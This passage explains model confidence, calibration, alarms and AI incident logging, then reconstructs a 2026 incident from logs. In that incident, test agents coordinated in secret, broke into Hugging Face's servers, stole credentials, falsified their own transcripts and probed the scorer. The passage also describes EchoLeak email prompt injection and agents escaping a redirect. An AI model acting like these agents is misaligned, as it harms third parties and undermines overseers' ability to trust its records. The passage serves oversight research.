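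3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up. This is the threshold *q*.
4. For a new image, the program outputs every label with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 images and a miss rate of 10 per cent, *q* is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30 per cent. An image with an 80 per cent probability of "boat" gets the single label "boat". If two labels have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the officer sees both and knows that the model can't narrow the answer to one.

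The set contains the right label at least 90 per cent of the time, even if the model is poor, as long as the new image comes from the same source as the other 99. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it does not exceed *q*. If the new image is hazy and the others were clear, its score will tend to be high and will be in the top ten places more than 10 per cent of the time, so the guarantee no longer holds.

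Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average. Suppose 90 per cent of images are clear and the rest are hazy, and the sets contain the right label for 94 per cent of the clear images but only 54 per cent of the hazy ones. The average is exactly the promised 90 per cent, but on a hazy night the officer's set omits the right label nearly half the time.

### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a change that makes a model's inputs unlike the data it was trained or tested on. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested how well confidence estimates remain reliable under it. The study compared ordinary models, temperature scaling, ensembles and several other methods on images, text and ad-click data. For photographs, it applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each.

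Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the distortion increased, but some methods held up much better than others. On the worst-affected quarter of the distorted photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, the calibration error was at least 0.164 for an ordinary model, 0.129 with temperature scaling and 0.053 for an ensemble of ten models. On smaller images, an ensemble of five models gave most of the benefit. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made the probabilities worse.

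Confidence was least reliable on inputs that belonged to none of the categories a model was trained on. Most networks trained on handwritten digits gave high-confidence answers when given letters. In a test on bacterial DNA that included bacteria from outside the training categories, even the best method was right less than 65 per cent of the time when its confidence was 90 per cent or more.

These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. But the weakness of temperature scaling follows from its formula, so a larger model would not remove it.

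### Asking a language model how sure it is

One of several possible signs of a language model's uncertainty is the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. Low probabilities may indicate uncertainty about the answer, but they also reflect the choice of wording. A model can have no uncertainty about the capital of France and still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris". Many companies also keep the full probabilities of their commercial models private.

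Another option is to prompt the model to output its confidence as a number. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but the number is just more text the model has produced.

One can also ask a model the same question several times and compare the meanings of its answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that incompatible answers suggest the model lacks the knowledge to support any of them. This method requires several runs and misses mistakes the model makes every time.

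*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on long research tasks, in which a model searches the web and then answers a difficult question. The table shows average AUROC for two models on three sets of questions.

| Signal | Runs per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence with the final answer | 1 | 0.84 |
| Agreement between answers (one of the best measures) | 8 | 0.82 |
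| Token probabilities (perplexity) | 1 | 0.75 |

Asking the model for its confidence worked as well as running it eight times and checking how often its answers agreed. On a set of expert-level exam questions, however, agreement worked better for both models.

Tests of stated confidence in 2026 found large differences between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on almost everything but was right about 82 per cent of the time. In a version of the test that buried the evidence, the model gave only five answers a confidence below 90 per cent. Four of them were wrong, but so were about 22 of the 118 answers with higher confidence. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Sol's 16-point gap between confidence and accuracy is large,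 but small differences mean little because the test had only about 120 questions.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used multiple-choice questions and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Lower scores are better. Two models scored better than the human tester, although one person is a weak benchmark. The best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103 and was underconfident on all four types of question. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Scores generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better. Guo and colleagues found the opposite effect of size in 2017.

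A model's confidence can be somewhat informative even on problems nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to settle. They dropped 13 after an audit and had it attempt the remaining 87. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, which is high enough to help decide which conjectures to try first but much too low to decide which proofs to leave unchecked.

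### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep making up answers partly because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, so admitting ignorance never scores better. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

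They proposed stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and taking away *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, then

expected score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. A model that is 80 per cent confident therefore gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60 per cent confident loses 0.6.

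*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, gives an example of the incentive. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but ranked slightly lower on accuracy. The researchers also had four frontier models answer each of 4,326 questions twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a company competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use this method.

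Scoring is only part of the explanation, because Kalai and colleagues also showed that a model learns some errors before anyone scores its answers. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should make up at least 20 per cent of birthdays after its first stage of training, even if the text contains no mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid made-up answers by declining to answer, but it can decline the right ones only if it can tell which answers it has made up. Developers can also penalise guessing in their own training without waiting for public leaderboards to change, so the scoring argument doesn't excuse them.

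*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tested a change of this kind. Training that rewards a model only for correct answers often makes its calibration worse. The researchers had the model state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.90 at 95 per cent confidence but only −0.04 at 20 per cent. The model scores highest on average when it states its true chance of being right. Accuracy and calibration both improved. A model trained this way may still guess, but the scoring encourages it to report low confidence when it does.

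Abstention also varies widely between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed them to reply that the species was unknown. They did so in 66 per cent of cases and made up a classification in 34 per cent. Abstention rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 92 per cent, and the best was GPT-5-nano, a small model, so declining appropriately does not depend only on size. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on invented names, so a fair test also has to include real species and count how often the model declines those.

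### Long tasks by agents

A supervisor of an AI agent needs to be warned while there is still time to step in. Li and colleagues asked five open-weight models to state their confidence at every step of the research tasks. Confidence at the end distinguished successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 across the five models. Halfway through, no signal they tested averaged above 0.60, and 90 per cent of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals did not help.

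The models were also overconfident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77 per cent, but only 31 per cent of those runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65 per cent, which was still far too high.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. On one set of web-search questions, the agent gave up its line of search and started another at least once in 87 per cent of runs. Low confidence in a failed line of search is a poor predictor of how the next one will go. Confidence became much more informative after the last change, ending up 15 points above its earlier average in successful runs and 6 points below it in failed ones.

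They then treated low confidence as an alarm. Caught failures are the share of failed runs that triggered the alarm, and true alarms are the share of alarms that came from failed runs.

| Alarm sounds when confidence is | Halfway: failures caught | Halfway: true alarms | At the end: failures caught | At the end: true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 62% | 68% | 46% | 95% |
| Below 90% | 96% | 64% | 76% | 88% |

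Since 62 per cent of all runs failed, an alarm on every run would have been correct 62 per cent of the time. The alarms raised halfway through were correct only slightly more often. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. This gave better results than interrupting it, for the same number of steps.

That advice suits an agent that only reads web pages, but not one that could delete a database before it reports low confidence. The results were more encouraging on 89 command-line tasks, where an agent can change files. Halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested, and agents changed direction less often. This is some evidence that early warnings work better on tasks with lasting effects, but 89 tasks are too few to rely on.

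Other researchers are trying to produce an earlier signal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent's confidence at each step against the task's eventual outcome, and reports that even a weak agent can learn to give a reliable early signal. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates the chance of success from the whole run rather than the final output alone. The first method seems more promising for a supervisor, because the second can't give its estimate until the run is over. But the agent in the first method learns from tasks with known outcomes, so its signal still needs testing on different kinds of tasks.

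### How many alarms are real

Confidence becomes an alarm when someone sets a level below which it should alert the operator. Suppose 2 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong, and the alarm catches 90 per cent of the errors and fires on 5 per cent of the correct outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
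| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27 per cent, are real, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. This is true even though the alarm is good by most standards and classifies 95 per cent of outputs correctly. For 90 per cent of alarms to be real, it could fire on only about 0.2 per cent of correct outputs.

As the system makes fewer errors, a smaller share of its alarms are real. If only 0.1 per cent of outputs were wrong, the same alarm would be real less than 2 per cent of the time. The agents' alarms in the previous table look accurate mainly because the agents failed often. If the end-of-run alarm at 90 per cent confidence had the same hit and false-alarm rates for an agent that failed 2 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real.

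People respond less to alarms that are usually false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In laboratory experiments published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. An officer who did this would check 27 per cent of the 670 alarms, because 180 of them flagged real errors. If she couldn't tell the real alarms from the false ones, she would catch about 48 of the 200 errors.

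In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. About 45 per cent were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. They often acted before the alert sounded, because they could see the aircraft on their own screens. Operators often have no independent way to check an AI system's output, and then they can't compensate for its errors as the controllers did.

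In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested graded warnings, which used colours or spoken phrases to show how likely a problem was. They found that these warnings could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

The arithmetic shows why they might. Suppose the officer's alarm has two levels, red and amber, and red fires on 60 per cent of errors and 0.2 per cent of correct outputs. The alarm then produces about 140 red alerts, of which 120 are real, and 530 amber alerts, of which 60 are real. If the share of alerts she checks in each colour matches the share that are real, she makes the same 180 or so checks as before but catches about 110 errors instead of 48.

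However, grading works here only because the errors mostly have lower confidence than the correct outputs that trigger false alarms. It would achieve almost nothing with a model that reports 98 per cent confidence in nearly every output. Grading also doesn't help when there is no time for an amber stage, or when the developer never decided which pattern should trigger a warning, as with the changing labels in Tempe.

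### Slow decline and single strange cases

Some models get less accurate over weeks, for example because salt builds up on the ferry's camera lens or a new kind of fishing boat becomes common. The company can detect this by comparing a sample of labels with radar and later images. If it checks 2,000 labels a week and expects 2 per cent to be wrong, it should find about 40 errors, and chance alone will rarely take the count above 59. If the error rate doubles, it should find about 80 in the first week.

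Smaller changes take longer to detect. At an error rate of 2.5 per cent, the weekly count would average 50, which looks normal. The four-week total would average 200, just above the limit of about 198 for that period, so the company would have roughly an even chance of noticing. If it did notice, it could clean the lens, choose a new temperature or retrain the model on recent images.

The sample has to be random. If the crew checks only the labels that set off an alarm, errors made with high confidence are never counted, and the model appears to improve as it becomes more overconfident. The company also has to find out the right answers, which is easy when radar can confirm a boat but much harder for a medical diagnosis or an agent's research report.

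Monitoring outcomes could not have helped the officer with the patch of haze, because one wrong label among thousands would not change any weekly figure, and the proof that it was wrong came after the ship had changed course. In a case like this, the only useful signals are those available at the time, such as disagreement between models or an alert from a detector of unfamiliar images. The system could also use a visibility meter to stop the image model from moving the track in haze without the officer's approval. This check doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability, but someone has to know in advance that haze is a problem.

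## AI incidents rebuilt from logs

If no warning sounds and the ferry runs aground, investigators have to work out why the image model moved the track. A ship's recorder would give them the rudder angle and the engine readings, but nothing about the model unless someone had arranged to store the camera frame, the label and the version of the model that produced the label.

### Proposals for an AI recorder

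In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry an equivalent of a flight data recorder, which they called an "ethical black box". It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant parts of the machine's internal state, so investigators could find out how a robot had caused an accident. The word "ethical" refers to accountability, since nobody can fairly assign blame without knowing what happened. Winfield and colleagues published a draft standard for ethical black boxes in social robots in 2022.

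Gregory Falco and colleagues applied the idea to AI systems more generally in 2021. They wanted companies to keep audit trails, assess risks before deploying a system, and show that it follows local rules. Independent auditors would check all three, so a company would need an audit trail even for a system that had never had an accident.

Most recorders for today's AI agents are debugging software. For each run they keep, they store every prompt, model call and tool call, which is most of what an investigator needs. But programmers can usually reproduce a bug, so these recorders often keep only a sample of runs and delete them after a while. Many also run on the same machines as the agent.

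### Causes and the records that test them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out a framework for what investigators should look for. Like the methods aviation investigators use for human error, it treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, and it sorts those causes into three types.

System causes come from how developers built the agent, including the training data and method, the system prompt (instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) and the scaffolding (ordinary code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual causes come from the task and its surroundings, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that returns errors or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm. The agent overlooks an input, misjudges what it means, chooses a bad course of action or carries out a good one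 badly.

| Record | Causes it helps to test |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation and change logs | System |
| User's prompts, web pages and other outside information | Contextual |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | Contextual |
| Reasoning text, responses, actions and times | All three |
| Model version, settings and access to the model | All three, mainly through reruns |

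One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public accounts establish a system cause (the software around the model missed the instructions) and a contextual cause (an attacker could put text where the assistant would read it). They don't establish whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two errors need different fixes, and investigators would need the activity log to tell which one occurred.

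The cognitive category is the hardest to use well, because "the agent failed to understand the email" may only redescribe what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues partly accept this, and use the category for observable flaws in behaviour without claiming a human-like mind. The category helps when it leads to a test. For example, an investigator could clearly label the email as coming from a stranger and run the model again. If the model still follows the email's instructions, confusion about the sender is probably not the explanation.

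### What a useful log holds

Suppose the ferry company also has an AI agent that schedules maintenance, and three weeks before the grounding it postponed the change of the fuel filter that later clogged. To find out why, an investigator would need:

- **The version** of the model and the scaffolding, with their settings. The company may have updated both since.
- **The full context**, meaning everything the model received, including its instructions and any page of the engine manual that the scaffolding supplied.
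- **The outputs**, including any that a filter blocked.
- **The reasoning text**, which may be incomplete or false but can suggest what to test.
- **Tool calls and their results.** The agent may have asked the stock system for a filter and received an error. Without the result, the log would suggest that the agent had checked the stock.
- **Times**, on a clock that the company's other systems share.
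- **What the human saw.** The agent may have written "filter change moved to March, no part found" while the manager's screen showed only "schedule updated".

A log can easily leave out the text displayed on screen, which may differ from the text the agent returned. Air France 447's flight recorder had the same gap, since it did not store the airspeed shown to the pilot who was flying.

Investigators can't fill gaps in a log by running the agent again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. If the agent postpones the filter change in 5 per cent of runs, the chance that 20 reruns all miss this is

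0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so an investigator could easily conclude that the agent never does it. The surroundings change too. The stock system may be working again, and a web page may have new text. The model may also be out of reach, as the main one was for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Rerunning a model can show what it tends to do and what would change that. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task, and found that adding the instructions and software used in its commercial products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This is useful evidence about prevention, though it is preliminary and comes from the company itself, and it doesn't establish what any agent did in July.

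### Rebuilding the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

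METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as theirs.

The investigators had two main records. The first was a copy of the message board, which contained about 1.2 million entries in the format the agents used for messages. Most of these entries were fragments of files. Reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning text.

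At first, OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked 15 messages about Hugging Face from a random sample and could trace only three to an agent in the set. In a larger check, OpenAI could trace only a quarter of about 300 messages, so most of the attack was missing from the data.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for any agent that had touched the board. Some were already in the first set. The new data changed the account substantially, and the investigators learned only then that agents had successfully tampered with some of their own records. A search for known signs of trouble mostly finds problems that investigators already know about.

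#### Times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these from moments when an agent received the real time, for example by checking the computer's clock. It assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced. If step 40 happened at 10:00 and step 60 at 10:10, step 50 is assumed to have happened at 10:05.

To test the method, the team hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times come in clusters, so the test favoured stretches where close neighbours made estimation easy. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The reconstructed times were right to within seconds for the ten moments when the agent had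 received the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten estimated between such moments.

Times accurate to within a few minutes are enough to follow an attack that lasted days, but they can't always show which of two agents acted first. One act of tampering seemed to happen before the message board existed, and METR suspects a misplaced section, a badly wrong time or a false detection. By comparison, the BEA aligned Air France 447's two recorders to within about a tenth of a second.

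#### Coverage and gaps

The investigators estimated how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered by drawing 100 random messages and having an AI agent look for the action that produced each one. It found the action for 93 messages, linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not link the last one to any of them. METR concluded that the transcripts cover slightly over 90 per cent of the board's activity. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 86 to 97 per cent.

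Some activity went missing when an agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of its transcript but left its messages on the board. Other transcripts end too early. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and METR does not know why.

The estimate covers only what agents did on this board, but they also exchanged files and messages elsewhere. The team's scans suggest that these other channels carried little of the traffic, though sampling the board at random cannot confirm that.

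#### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript of 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, and nearly 100 working years to read them all if each were that long. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI.

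These analysis agents were unreliable. One left out a large part of the data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless title, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that even this account might be too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

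GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, but was not confident it would have noticed lying.

Unreliable log analysis most affects conclusions about rare events. The scan found between three and six cases in which an agent mentioned alerting a human in its reasoning, and none in which an agent tried to. If the analysis was unreliable, it could easily have missed others. Investigators could measure how often it misses events by adding known ones to a copy of the logs and counting how many it finds, preferably using a model that had no part in the incident.

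#### Scope, time and publication

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI responded. They also excluded the agents' earlier message boards and later break-in to OpenAI's systems.

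OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of reasoning text to 30. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This is a good reason to want investigators who don't need a company's invitation.

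The BEA spent almost fourteen months on its final report after reading Air France 447's recorders, while METR's report appeared four weeks after its team first arrived.

#### What the logs explained

The two reports together provide evidence on all three types of cause. On system causes, OpenAI searched old training records and found that a model probed computer systems outside its task more often as one training run went on, and was sometimes rewarded for it. On contextual causes, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. On cognitive errors, the reasoning text suggests that the agents understood the situation but made the wrong decision. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its work, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

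The evidence on training comes from OpenAI alone, because it was outside the agreed scope for METR.

The reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the tasks. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had already decided that their task was impossible. METR's explanation is more specific, but it depends heavily on reasoning text that AI agents selected and summarised.

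Neither report includes much about the people involved. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. An investigator would need to know what the alert showed the staff to judge that decision, but OpenAI does not include this.

### When the system can change its own record

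About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified. METR found only small and obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than human readers, but it could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the one the investigators received, but neither report establishes whether they do.

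Flight recorders also store wrong values. Air France 447's recorder held false airspeeds because ice had blocked the probes. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, could look for physical faults and correct for them, because nothing on the aircraft was altering the record to get a better score. Someone reading an AI agent's log has to consider that the agent may have altered it for that reason.

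Engineers often suggest a tamper-evident log, and the usual design is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different one. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(text of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

The ferry's log might contain these three entries, with shortened fingerprints:

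| Entry | Text | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10 Image model: "boat", 55% confidence | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:11 Track moved 200 m left | b940 |
| 3 | 02:12 Message on bridge display: "Track updated" | 3fa8 |

If someone later changes 55 per cent to 95 per cent to make the detour look justified, entry 1 will have a different fingerprint, perhaps 21d7, which no longer matches the stored one. That person could recalculate all three fingerprints, but then the chain would no longer end in 3fa8. If the coastguard received 3fa8 at 02:12, it can tell that someone has altered the log. Without a copy of the last fingerprint stored elsewhere, the chain reveals only careless edits, because anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every fingerprint.

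A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If the display program logged "Track updated" while the screen was blank, the chain would preserve the false entry. The same limit applies to the Hugging Face transcripts. METR found many attempts to edit old entries but no successful ones, so a hash chain would have guarded against tampering that apparently failed, and it would not have detected the entries that were already false when they were logged.

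A better defence is to record events in logs the agent can't access. Network equipment can log each connection, and the server that receives a request can log what arrived. If these records conflict with the agent's transcript, at least one of them is wrong.

It is hard to keep a recorder out of the agents' reach. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents broke into a store of passwords and keys that included credentials for the company's monitoring tool. OpenAI made the copy of the message board after agents had gained control of the system that hosted the board. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board in any way that mattered, but cannot rule it out. A recorder on a separate network with separate passwords would be safer, and one owned by another organisation may be safer still.

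### Records kept by the other side

Another organisation's records helped identify the attacker in July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led to the company's own agents, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and that Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. These three matches between separately kept records are strong evidence that did not depend on the agents' own account of what they had done.

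The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the first sign was unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, which its security team noticed on 28 July during a test of agents' hacking skills. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at the test.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct an incident without the developer's help. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* analyses about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on public sites, mostly an old German-language wiki. The researchers restored deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, but it keeps only edits of more than 64 characters, so some short pages cannot be recovered. They also did not have the agents' reasoning text, which they say would reveal far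 more about why the agents acted as they did.

After an incident in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs, the evaluation firm testing the agents involved, both published reports. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff, without reaching any private data. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises both reports. Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. When it redirected them to a local copy of the site, they twice got back to the real one. Trajectory also described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

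A website's owner can normally see which requests reached its server, but not the instructions behind them or who was on leave. The tester knows those things but has a reason to play down the harm, which is harder to do when the owner is also publishing an account. Neely thinks that having both sides publish did more than any law to keep the two companies honest. He concedes that both had reputations to protect, and an affected party can't publish an account of an intrusion it never notices.

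### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Companies have three main objections to keeping and sharing complete logs. The weakest is the cost of storage, at least for text. At about 4 bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts of 3 million tokens each take up around 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The numbers inside a model take up much more space. If a model has 100 layers with 10,000 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number, storing them for one such transcript would take 6 terabytes. But developers who keep the model and the exact input can recalculate these numbers when an investigator needs them, so they don't have to store them. It is harder to save space on video and complete copies of an agent's surroundings.

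Deciding how long to keep logs is harder. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. These policies do not cover a company's own tests, but a 30-day limit could have erased early evidence in the Hugging Face case, where the agents' first message appeared on 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where an agent can do more harm, for example when it can spend a user's money.

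Longer storage strengthens the privacy objection, because an agent's log may include a person's emails, purchases and medical questions. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted log and giving the complete one only to investigators who ask for it. This works unless the private details matter to the cause, as in a case like EchoLeak, where the malicious email is the main evidence. Redaction can also fail unexpectedly, as the NTSB discovered when people reconstructed cockpit audio from images it had published.

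If each link in a hash chain uses a fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself, the company can blank out a private entry and leave its fingerprint. Readers can still check that nobody has changed the rest. Each entry needs a random number mixed in before hashing, because otherwise someone could recover a blanked-out phone number by trying every possible one.

Companies also regard system prompts, training methods and reasoning text as trade secrets, which is reasonable because competitors could learn from them. One way to address this concern is the approach used at OpenAI, where investigators read complete transcripts on the company's premises and published far less than they saw. However, nobody else can check their interpretation. Outsiders without such access have very little information. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that METR compiled mostly from companies' public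 documents, notes that the published details are often too sparse to grade an incident easily.

Outside access also does not settle who decides what is secret. OpenAI made that decision about its own incident, and the investigators could only report whether they thought something important was missing. An independent body could instead hear the company's case for each redaction and rule on it, as a judge does with confidential evidence. It would need the complete logs, which a company could not provide if it had already deleted them.

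## What laws, standards and voluntary schemes require

Whether a company may delete its AI logs depends on where it operates and what the system does. The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules, with separate duties on logging, information and human oversight, but those duties do not apply yet.

### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The duties cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These are either stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, or AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. It uses "operator" for both, not for the person at the controls.

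The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026 according to National Law Review, postponed the duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A private clinic that buys a diagnostic system in July 2028 could therefore use it for years without these protections.

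Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The log has to cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum contents for log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a police list. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input behind each match, and the people who verified the result. They don't have to include the model version, or the image of someone the system failed to recognise, because the requirement covers only inputs that led to a match.

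*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised, which these logs don't capture. Article 12 is worded loosely enough to support this reading, but also a much narrower one that would be cheaper for providers.

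Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would have been long enough to preserve the earliest evidence of the Hugging Face attack. But the duty would probably not have applied, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Act excludes most testing of AI before it reaches the market.

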